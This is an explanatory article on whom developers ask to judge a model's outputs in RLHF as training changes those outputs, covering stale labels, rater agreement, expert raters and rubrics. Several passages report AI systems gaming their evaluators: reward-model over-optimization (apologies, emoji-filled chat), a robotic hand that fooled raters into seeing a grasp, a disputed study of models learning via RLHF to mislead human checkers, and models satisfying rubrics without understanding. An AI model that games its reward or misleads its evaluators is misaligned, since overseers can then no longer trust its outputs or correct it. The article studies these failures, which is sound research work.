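# Whose Judgments to Seek as a Model's Outputs Change During Training

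## How models learn from preferences, and two ways their outputs outrun the raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on language models, after a model has learned to predict text and to imitate sample answers. It suits qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone, and it works because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not easily write a good one. Christiano and colleagues popularized its present form in 2017. Casper, Davies and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that it had become the main way of preparing language models for release. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer instead, but such checks capture only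 a narrow notion of quality. Liu, Shi and Sun, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treat them as a complement to human judgment rather than a replacement.

Raters are the people who judge a model's outputs; the literature also calls them annotators, labelers, evaluators or teachers. A developer hires them to judge what the model writes at the start of training. Training then changes the outputs, and people who could judge a clumsy summary or a ten-line program may be the wrong people to ask a few months later. Whom the developer should ask instead, if anyone, depends on what has gone wrong.

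### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. Usually, the policy writes two outputs for the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a numerical score to a single output for a given prompt. This training raises the score of the output the rater picked and lowers the score of the other, until the difference between the two scores predicts the raters' picks reasonably well.

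From then on, the reward model replaces the raters. The policy generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, a policy that moves far from its starting version may produce outputs that score well only because of the reward model's errors. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from that version. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the raters' picks, but they still need raters to compare outputs.

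After this process, the policy writes differently, as intended. The developer can stop there, or save a copy of the policy (a checkpoint), have raters compare its outputs, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again. When raters keep providing new judgments on the policy's latest outputs, researchers call this online preference learning.

### How a rater chooses

To learn from picks, one needs an assumption about how picks relate to quality. The standard one is:

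P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

P is the probability that the rater picks output A over output B. The numbers u_A and u_B measure the quality of the two outputs, and exp is the exponential function. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably this rater picks the better output. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and when β is large the rater picks the better output nearly every time. With β = 1 for everyone, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952.

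If a rater has β = 1 and two outputs differ in quality by 2, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%, that the rater picks the better one. Two such raters, judging independently, agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79%. If the quality gap shrinks to 0.2, each rater is right 55% of the time, and the two agree 50.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. A majority vote of about 140 independent raters would be needed at this smaller gap to match the accuracy of one rater at the larger gap.

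The same raters find comparisons harder when a policy's outputs become more alike in quality. Training tends to have that effect because it removes the bad outputs that made the choice easy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected that the very best samples would become harder to identify reliably as samples improved. Meta saw this happen while collecting over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of pairs annotators marked as negligibly different or unsure rose sharply over the batches, while the share with a strong preference fell. Meta was also adding annotators during those weeks, so the outputs were not the only thing that changed, but its researchers attributed the trend to better models producing two equally good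 responses.

The same pattern appears when people repeat their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses a second time after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same side again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% of cases where they had called it slightly better. The sample is too small to establish the size of the difference, but the direction matches the formula's prediction.

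The formula uses only the product of the rationality parameter, β, and the quality gap, so a rater with β = 10 who faces a gap of 0.2 does exactly as well as a rater with β = 1 who faces a gap of 2. Someone who sees agreement fall from 79% to 50.5% cannot tell from that alone whether the quality gap or the raters' β has fallen to a tenth of its earlier value.

Using a single β for each rater is also a simplification. Liu and colleagues point out that the same person may be highly reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others. Some recent models let β vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background.

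### Old labels that no longer cover the new outputs

Close pairs are harder to judge, but that isn't a failure, because the choice matters little when two outputs are nearly equal. Two other problems can arise as outputs change, and they need different remedies. In the first, raters could still judge the new outputs well, but nobody has asked them to, so the reward model relies on labels for outputs that the policy no longer produces.

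*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained against such a model can raise its score by apologizing more, whether or not the answer improves. This is an example of over-optimization, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while real quality falls.

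Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effect without the expense of human raters. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model to supply the labels, fitted a second reward model to those labels, and optimized a policy against the second model. This let them track both the fitted model's score and the gold-standard score, which the experiment treated as the measure of real quality. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold-standard score rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and then declined. In the reinforcement learning runs, the usual KL penalty raised the fitted model's score at a given KL divergence but produced no measurable gain in the gold-standard score.

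Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use distribution shift to explain why a reward model that predicts its own data well can go wrong in this way. Distribution shift here means that the policy's outputs move away from those the reward model has seen. A reward model only approximates human judgment, and its training finds the best approximation for the outputs in its data. Once the policy writes other outputs, a different approximation would be best, so even unlimited labels on the old outputs would not fix the mismatch.

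They tested the idea without any new labels by reweighting the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs the current policy was more likely to write. On a summarization task with a small model, the policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a gold-standard reward model. Their method also changed the penalty to measure distance from the model at the most recent stage instead of the original model. In a separate single run, that change alone accounted for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. So the reweighting seems to help, but it is probably the smaller part of the gain.

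*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of a model for social chat with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the human annotators' picks in the September batch, but between 56% and 58% in the October, November and December batches, where guessing gives 50%. A reward model also trained on the newer comparisons predicted 74.2% of the picks in the December batch.

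That last number matters most for telling the two problems apart. Meta kept its annotation guidelines largely unchanged, and annotators' picks on the newest outputs were as predictable as their earlier picks on the old ones. If the annotators had been guessing, no reward model could have predicted their picks that well. The annotators were still consistent, but the old labels had gone out of date. The users' prompts also changed between batches, so the drop does not measure the effect of the new outputs alone.

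The twelfth version of the same model is a case of over-optimization in a live product. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, while successful versions had typically won between 50% and 65%. In a test on real users, one measure of engagement rose by only 0.05% and the other fell by 2.9%. The responses had also filled up with emojis. Meta's team afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning. Engagement is a commercial target and not the same as quality, but the score diverged from the target just as it had when Gao and colleagues produced the effect artificially.

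### Raters who can no longer judge

Fresh labels do not help if the raters cannot see what is wrong with the new outputs. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched two-dimensional images of a robotic hand and rated its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it, and the raters could not tell that it wasn't. Asking them to rate the latest behavior would have produced more approval of the same behavior.

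With text, the obstacle is usually the difficulty of the task. The same survey cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people evaluating model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. This is evidence that raters can fail on language, but not that they fail more as training goes on.

The best-known attempt to show that RLHF can teach models to mislead people is in dispute. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave students with programming experience ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Their error rate was 31.3% on programs the model wrote before RLHF and 45.7% on programs it wrote afterward. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training set-up had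 truncated roughly a third of the programming problems. In a companion experiment on questions about stories, it had cut most stories so short that the text no longer contained the answer. When they repaired one version of the story experiment and used a newer model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behavior did not appear. They did not rerun the programming experiment or the study with human raters, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible. The rise in errors may therefore be real for the model tested but weak evidence about ordinary training.

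Cases like the robotic hand also fall outside the choice formula. Under the formula, raters choose the better output more than half the time whenever β is above zero, so a majority vote among enough raters will identify it. But when an output fools raters in the same way, they favor the worse output, and adding raters only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### Measures of agreement

Researchers seldom know the true quality of an output, so they often measure how much raters agree instead. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to interpret, but raters who both use the same label most of the time will often agree by chance.

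Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Zero means no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. Two annotators for *RideWay* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, agreed on 78.3% of 23 pairs, with a kappa of 0.658, which implies a chance agreement of about 36%. The correction can be large. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether legal answers were faithful to their sources, yet a version of kappa for several raters was lower for faithfulness than for the other qualities they judged. Because kappa depends on the mix of labels, it can also change when the outputs change and the raters do not.

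The intraclass correlation is used for numerical scores, such as marks out of ten. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error.

None of these measures whether the raters are right. People watching the robotic hand could have agreed with one another almost perfectly.

### Four answers

When a policy changes, its developer has to decide on the rater pool, the set of people or AI judges to consult at the next stage. The developer can keep the same raters and pay for new labels on the latest outputs, which suits cases where the old labels are stale. It can bring in experts if it believes ordinary raters can no longer judge specialized work. It can also use rater selection, which means calculating whose judgment to buy for each comparison from estimates of each rater's β and price. Or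 it can replace human raters with AI judges for most comparisons. Liu and colleagues report that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue at far lower cost, but a biased judge passes its bias on to the policy.

These answers differ on four points of fact. Paying for experts is worthwhile only if ordinary raters fail as outputs improve. Estimates of β make sense if raters disagree because of error, but much less sense if they hold different standards. Calculating whom to ask belongs with active learning, which means choosing items to label by how informative each label should be, and it has to work better than choosing raters at random. Every plan that uses people has to account for how tiredness and lack of time affect their judgment.

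## Keep the same raters and renew their labels

When a policy changes during training, the least disruptive response is to keep the same raters and ask them about the latest outputs. This can be enough, as it was for Meta's social chat model. Its annotators' choices stayed as predictable as before, while the accuracy of the reward model trained on their earlier choices fell close to chance. If only the labels are out of date, new raters add nothing the existing ones couldn't provide, and they need instruction and feedback before they apply the same standard.

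A stable pool also makes results easier to interpret. Suppose a developer replaces its raters in the same month that it updates the policy, and the policy's win rate against a fixed rival rises from 55% to 65%. The outputs may have improved, or the new raters may like longer answers. To find out, the developer would need both pools to judge the same outputs, so it would still have to pay the old raters.

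### The first online experiments

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of whether fresh labels help in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The OpenAI team trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction happily or with vivid physical description, and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters from the data-labeling company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. In the offline version they judged only outputs from the original model, and in the online version they kept judging new outputs from the model as it trained.

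The online version followed a schedule:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/T)²)

Here l(n) is the number of labels required before training episode n, N₀ is the number at the start, N is the final total, and T is the total number of episodes, two million. The schedule required raters to deliver three quarters of the labels beyond the initial set by halfway through training, and training paused if they fell behind. The team trained the reward model once before reinforcement learning began and 19 more times during it, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far.

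On the style tasks, online collection made no difference. With 5,000 labels each, raters preferred the online and offline models equally often on happiness, and preferred the online model 52% of the time on description. On summarization, with 60,000 labels each, the online model won on 64% of Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may need very little data. The summarization result is noisy, because the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. More labels should not make a model worse, so chance differences between training runs can evidently move these win rates by ten points or more.

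Online collection also weakened quality control. Scale mixed in test items on which trusted raters had agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. But the test items came from the original model, so they looked less like the real work as the policy changed. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. An earlier version of the project had asked for scores from 1 to 10, which drifted during training as raters adjusted to the new outputs. For future work, the team planned to collect labels in batches and keep the reward model fixed while the policy trained between batches.

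### Training raters to share a standard

The Reddit summarization model copied whole sentences 71% of the time and the news model 98%, yet raters preferred their summaries to human-written ones on 96% and 84% of items, respectively. Ziegler's team suspected that some raters were checking mainly for copying, which is a quick way to make sure that a summary is accurate. Raters and researchers agreed on the best of four outputs between 38% and 46% of the time, depending on the task, compared with about 60% among researchers and 25% by chance.

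Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix this by moving to batches and working closely with the raters. They gave the raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback on their performance. When choosing between two summaries, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, the source of the 23% disagreement often cited from early projects. That 23% is a poor estimate of the raters' error rate, because the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

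The team also checked whether the raters' standard was changing, which it called labeler drift. Most batches included pairs that compared a summary from a model without RLHF with the summary written by the post's author. If raters' preference between these two sources had changed over the months, the raters had probably changed, but the preference stayed roughly constant. The check takes little effort, but a change is informative only if enough of the same people remain in the pool.

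OpenAI continued the practice. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often gave detailed comments on the first one's work, and the first could reply. For InstructGPT, a model trained to follow written instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. OpenAI screened them partly on how well they agreed with researchers about sensitive content and about which outputs were better, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect data from raters. These raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 77.3% agreement in a separate group that had taken no screening test, so there is no sign that the screening made raters more consistent with each other. OpenAI kept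 the same pool but revised its instructions throughout the project as it learned from the raters' feedback. *Decoding Alignment* found no comparable information about the raters for GPT-4.

The 37% figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for which Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. The researchers spot-checked how well raters wrote and how interesting their conversations with the model were, rather than selecting them by agreement. They guessed that good writers would also be good judges, and otherwise let raters decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. When the researchers later labeled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the raters about 63% of the time.

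OpenAI's training may well explain some of the gap between 77% and 63%, but the tasks also differed. Judging a summary of at most 48 tokens (words or parts of words) against a short post is a narrower job than judging replies in an open conversation on any topic. OpenAI's raters had also learned to agree with the researchers, so their agreement shows that the training worked but is little evidence that the researchers' standard was good. At Anthropic, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. A model trained on many people's choices can average out some of their individual errors, so not all of the raters' 37% disagreement with the researchers carries over into training.

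### Weekly renewal at Anthropic

Anthropic's reward models were least reliable on high-scoring outputs, and the researchers attributed this to a shortage of labels there. A policy trained to earn high scores produces such outputs, so they used each new policy to collect more comparisons of them. For about five weeks, they retrained the reward model and the policy roughly weekly, adding new labels to the old ones. Since reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, they showed raters outputs from several checkpoints at once to preserve some variety.

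The new comparisons filled the upper end of the score range. On average, the final reward model scored outputs from the original model lowest, outputs that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several attempts (usually 16) higher, and outputs from the online policies highest. Its accuracy in predicting raters' picks fell across these three groups, from 74% to 70% to 67%. The drop fits the choice formula, under which picks are harder to predict when two outputs have closer scores, so it does not show that the raters had become worse at judging.

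The team tested whether fresh outputs help, and not just additional labels, by training two policies on helpfulness datasets of equal size, with all other settings the same. One used about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's outputs. The other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

The experiment held almost everything fixed except Anthropic's pool of raters, which changed over the project and, the researchers warned, had probably improved. The later comparisons in the mixture therefore came from newer outputs and possibly from better raters, which makes it harder to judge online training. The newer outputs probably explain most of the gain, but the researchers would have needed a fixed pool of raters to tell how much.

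Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a large reward model in place of human raters, which kept the judge the same across four rounds of labeling and training. They trained a small language model and collected preferences for 1,000 instructions in each round. After one round, the judge's scores collapsed for a policy that had moved far from its starting point, but after four rounds, policies at the same distance still scored well. Gains became small after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained under every method.

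Keeping every old label and adding the new ones worked best. Part of the advantage came from quantity, since this gave the reward model four times as much data. But reward models trained on a constant amount of data, sampled from all rounds, still did much better than the first-round model, which suggests that covering the new outputs helps. Policies that restarted from the original model each round improved steadily, while those that continued from the previous round's policy often failed to recover once they had over-optimized, even with fresh labels. The results from Wolf and colleagues therefore give developers a reason to renew labels before the policy goes badly wrong.

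### Correcting old labels without buying new ones

Each renewal costs money, but a developer can't replace it with labels of old outputs, however many it has. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the reward model that fits the old outputs best is generally not the one that fits the new outputs best. In statistical terms, its estimate is inconsistent, meaning that it does not get arbitrarily close to the right answer as data accumulate.

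π₁ is the policy whose outputs people labeled, and πᵢ is the current policy. The reward model parameters θ° best predict raters' picks on outputs from π₁, and θ* best predict them on outputs from πᵢ. Training the reward model on labels of π₁'s outputs moves its parameters toward θ°, but improving the current policy requires θ*. θ° and θ* are equally good at the start of policy training, when πᵢ is still π₁, but generally not afterwards. Each policy update relies on the reward model's scores, so errors in those scores affect the updates, and training may never reach the best policy.

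The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model reproduces human judgment exactly. Suppose raters prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line relating score to length. If the first policy writes between 50 and 150 words, the fitted line slopes upward, and a million more labels on such answers will only make the estimate of that slope more precise. A policy trained on that score will soon write 300-word answers, where the line should slope downward.

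Their reweighting of old comparisons is a form of importance weighting, a standard statistical method for using data from one source to estimate something about another. Each old comparison of outputs a and b for the same prompt gets the weight

w = πᵢ(a)πᵢ(b) / (π₁(a)π₁(b))

where πᵢ(a) is the probability that the current policy writes a, and likewise for the other terms. If the current policy is four times as likely as the old one to write a and three times as likely to write b, the comparison counts twelvefold. Training on the weighted labels then aims at θ* instead of θ°.

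The full ratio also includes the probability that a rater prefers a to b. This probability is in both the numerator and the denominator, but it cancels only if the raters' standard has not changed. Weighting can make old labels represent new outputs but not new raters, so the method suits a developer who plans to keep the same raters.

With three other models, the method raised win rates against reference summaries by 9 to 28 points. The largest gain came where ordinary training had done unusually badly. On chatbot tasks, the gains were only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, both supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Most of these figures come from single runs, and none come from human raters.

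Probabilities of whole passages can differ between two policies by enormous factors, which would let a handful of comparisons dominate training. Large weights also weaken the guarantee, since a tenfold increase in the largest weight requires roughly a hundredfold increase in labels to keep the same error bound. The language experiments therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a million-to-one ratio into a weight of about 1.014. With weights so close to equal, the retrained reward model had learned from almost the same data as the first. The two ablations, versions of the method with parts removed, kept the first reward model throughout, so they do not show whether the benefit came from the weights or from replacing a reward model that the policy had learned to exploit. The theory explains well why old labels mislead, but the experiments are weaker evidence that weighting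 solves the problem.

The method also needs the probability that the original policy gave to each labeled output, which a developer may not have for data collected elsewhere. Even correct weights do not guarantee an optimal policy.

Domain adaptation, which transfers what a model has learned from labeled data to a different kind of unlabeled data, doesn't need those probabilities. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) train a reward model on old labels while a second component, the critic, measures how far apart the old and new outputs are in the model's internal representations. Training adjusts the representations to shrink that distance, so that what the reward model has learned about good and bad old outputs also applies to the new ones. In one experiment, they sampled the policy's latest outputs after each pass of training and adapted the reward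 model to them. On prompts where the right response was clearly either to help or to refuse, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model.

The approach can match the wrong things, such as good earlier outputs with bad new ones. It also struggles when the change is large. Wu and Choudhury used it with a model trained on scores for fragments of student essays and tested on whole essays. The model's predictions correlated with human scores at 0.577, compared with 0.516 for a model trained on the fragments alone. A model trained on labels for whole essays reached 0.857, so in that case the approach was a poor substitute for new human labels.

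A different design might keep old labels useful for longer. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which compares two outputs and predicts which one people would prefer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer one output to the other, whichever policy wrote them. The developer can therefore keep the model and update it with new comparisons as training proceeds. With limited data, it will still be less accurate on unfamiliar outputs. The correct prediction also depends on which people the developer asks, so a new rater pool would change it even for old pairs.

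### When the raters share the error

All of this assumes the raters can judge the new outputs. Where they can't, as with the robotic hand, fresh labels just repeat the same error. The copied summaries of 2019 seem to be an example. Raters judged the policy's latest outputs throughout training, and their approval of copying went into each new reward model.

Even there, the raters may have been partly right. In both projects, raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. Ziegler's team took this as a sign that raters were not judging the quality it wanted. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues examined the 20 of 143 cases in which their own raters had most strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the human-written summary had left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters'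 explanations made sense. If they had replaced the raters for disagreeing with the reference summaries, they would have dismissed people for noticing real faults.

The evidence for renewal does little to answer the objection. In the simulation by Wolf's team, the judge's scores define quality, so the judge cannot be fooled. OpenAI's drift check would not detect the problem either, because raters can judge familiar pairs exactly as before and still overlook errors in the newest outputs. Comparing raters' judgments of these outputs with researchers' judgments would reveal it, provided the researchers can judge them. If they can't, the developer needs a few judgments from people who can, at least to correct the reward model, while the regular raters keep supplying most of the labels.

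## Bring in experts as the outputs become specialized

When the regular raters can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, a developer can pay people who can. A tax adviser will notice that a chatbot has relied on a deduction that no longer exists, but most other people won't. Raters who miss the error still have to pick one of two answers, so they go by qualities they can see, such as smoothness, length or a confident tone. The reward model learns to give answers with those qualities higher scores, and training then produces more of them.

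### What happens when raters cannot check

The choice formula shows why this can get worse as the policy changes. Suppose a correct answer is worth 2 points more than a wrong one, and a polished answer 1 point more than a plain one. An expert with β = 1 who compares a plain, correct answer with a polished, wrong one weighs 2 points for correctness against 1 for polish, and picks the correct answer 73% of the time. A rater with the same β who notices only the polish gives the correct answer 0 points and the wrong one 1, and picks the correct answer 27% of the time.

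The same rater may have done well a few months earlier. If a weak model's badly written answers also tend to be the ones with wrong facts, a rater who picks the more polished answer picks the correct one 73% of the time. Once training has made every answer polished, that rater can only guess, even though their ability hasn't changed.

This account has some support from inside the industry. For *You Could Be Next*, published in *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*, the journalist Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. He writes that AI companies began to worry around early 2025 that progress was leveling off, because training on ordinary raters' grades had given them chatbots that were "very good at sounding smart" but too unreliable to be useful. Software engineering, where work can be checked automatically, was the exception. This is a reporter's summary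 of what the industry believed, and it doesn't show whether the answers were unreliable because of the raters' limits or for other reasons. Controlled comparisons of professionals with crowd workers come mainly from translation.

The argument also applies only to aspects of quality that non-experts can't see. For example, Meta did not need an expert to notice that its social chat model was using too many emojis.

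### xAI's switch to specialists

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, made the change abruptly. On September 12, 2025, it laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team, the largest team in the company, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. That left about 1,000 of the original 1,500, by the count in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The company calls these workers AI tutors, and the cuts fell mainly on generalists. The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) quotes the email they received, which announced the "expansion and prioritisation of our specialist AI tutors". In a public post, xAI promised to enlarge its specialist team tenfold immediately and invited applications across science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

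The tutors did more than compare outputs. The generalists sorted and described raw data, and xAI wanted the specialists to supply their own text, audio and video as well as labels. So the layoffs reflect a view about human data in general, not just judgments of outputs.

Nine months later, xAI paused its hiring of specialists. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026), published on June 3, reports that the company had been recruiting accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians since January, and describes the pause as a potential shift in how xAI develops its technology. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk's xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok 'AI Tutors'*, Bloomberg's sources said that the human resources department was overwhelmed and did not expect the pause to be permanent, so the pause doesn't show that specialists had disappointed.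 Within days, Liang (2026), in *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China*, reported that xAI was recruiting again, this time for Chinese tutors. The team also got a new head that week, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) notes that it still included "hundreds of experts" in subjects from finance to science.

The pause therefore looks more like a hiring bottleneck than a change of mind. Neither the layoffs nor the pause shows whether specialists improved Grok. To find out, xAI would have had to train two versions of the model, one on each group's labels, and ask people who could check the answers to compare the two versions.

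### The market for expert raters

Most of xAI's rivals rely instead on contractors from outside firms. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) compares four of these firms, Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, to an Uber for AI-training talent. They recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, sometimes for hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor began in 2023 as a jobs platform that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. It moved into training data because so many AI developers asked it for professionals, and in 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. According to Dzieza, about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees.

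Advertised pay depends heavily on the field. In October 2026, recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform that has long supplied people for online studies and now also supplies them for data work.

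The top rates are not typical. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from public listings, shows that on December 4, 2026, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, while Volga Partners advertised $24. The jobs within that category surely differ, and workers don't always earn the advertised rate. Still, a developer who knows only that a lawyer judged its outputs can infer little about how much anyone paid for the lawyer's work.

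Companies still hire generalists, but the word's meaning has changed. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a listing open in October 2026, offered $50 to $60 an hour. Applicants needed either current or recent master's studies, or both a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" and two to three years of experience. Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's early contractors would not have met these requirements.

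### From comparisons to written criteria

Much of this money pays for writing, and comparing outputs is now only part of the job. Dzieza describes a chain of tasks in which one professional writes a prompt that someone in their field might give a chatbot, and then a rubric, a detailed checklist of what a good answer must contain. Others grade the rubric, use it to grade the chatbot's answers, or write a "golden output", the ideal answer. Some also write out each step of their reasoning for the model to imitate. A single prompt and rubric can take several hours.

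A rubric makes better use of an expert's time than a comparison in one respect, which is that it can be reused. A comparison covers only two outputs and soon goes out of date, whereas a rubric for a legal question can score every answer the policy writes to that question. A lower-paid grader or an AI judge can apply it. For instance, an expert who knows that a contract claim has a time limit can add that point to the rubric, and anyone can then check whether an answer mentions it.

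But written criteria need renewing, just as labels do, because the expert who writes them has to foresee the model's mistakes. A checklist based on this month's answers may omit an error that appears only after further training, and a model trained against the checklist can learn to mention every item without understanding any of them. The data firms partly address this by asking for "stumpers", prompts that the current model fails. As the model improves, workers have to find harder prompts and write new rubrics for them. For one kind of project, groups of lawyers, bankers or consultants first spend days inventing the emails, slides and forecasts of an imaginary company. Another team then looks for tasks in this setting that the model fails and writes more detailed rubrics for those.

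### Making a few expert judgments go further

Experts can't score every output that a policy tries during training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to use fewer expert judgments. They have in mind tasks that experts can judge well but slowly and that software can't check, such as research planning.

In their basic procedure, a proxy model scores the policy's outputs in place of the expert, and the policy trains on those scores. Training stops when the expert's scores start to fall, which is the sign of over-optimization. The expert then writes feedback on a sample of the latest outputs, the researchers use it to update the proxy, and the process repeats. Stopping early matters because they found over-optimization difficult to reverse, as Wolf's team had.

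In the experiments, a stronger language model stood in for the human expert, and a weaker one served as both policy and proxy, to imitate people supervising a model that has less expertise than they do. In the first setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued each story and scored it out of 100. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and wrote a plan for the best first experiment, detailed enough for someone to carry out in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The proposals came from two training programs for alignment researchers, with about 300 used for training and 60 for testing.

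To see how much a perfect supply of expertise could achieve, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. The expert's average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then reported every other method as the share of that gain it recovered:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

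A method that raised the story score by 13.65 points would therefore recover 35%. Training on the proxy's scores without the expert's feedback recovered 8% for stories and 39% for plans, even though the expert checked regularly to decide when to stop.

Ye and Benton tried two main ways of passing the expert's feedback to the proxy. Prompting adds guidance to the proxy's instructions without training it further, while fine-tuning trains it on the expert's critiques.

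| How the proxy learned | Short stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Prompting with rubrics | up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smaller samples | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, larger samples | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

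For prompting, the expert model read ten outputs together with its own critiques and the proxy's, then wrote a rubric to correct the proxy's judgment. In the story setting, the researchers generated 20 rubrics this way and kept the three whose scores best tracked the expert's on 800 stories. They then trained the policy 50 steps at a time, and the expert scored 100 new outputs after each round. If the expert's scores had dropped by more than one standard deviation, they generated new rubrics. The researchers used most of the expert samples to choose rubrics and check for over-optimization, and very few to write the rubrics.

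Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. Later rubrics hardly helped, and the proxy soon gave almost every story close to full marks. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the proxy without any feedback. Rubrics written separately for each task, which are closer to what the data firms sell, also added little in either setting. These results give reason to doubt that expert-written criteria will stay useful through a long training run, although the firms' clients may apply them with much stronger models than Qwen3-8B.

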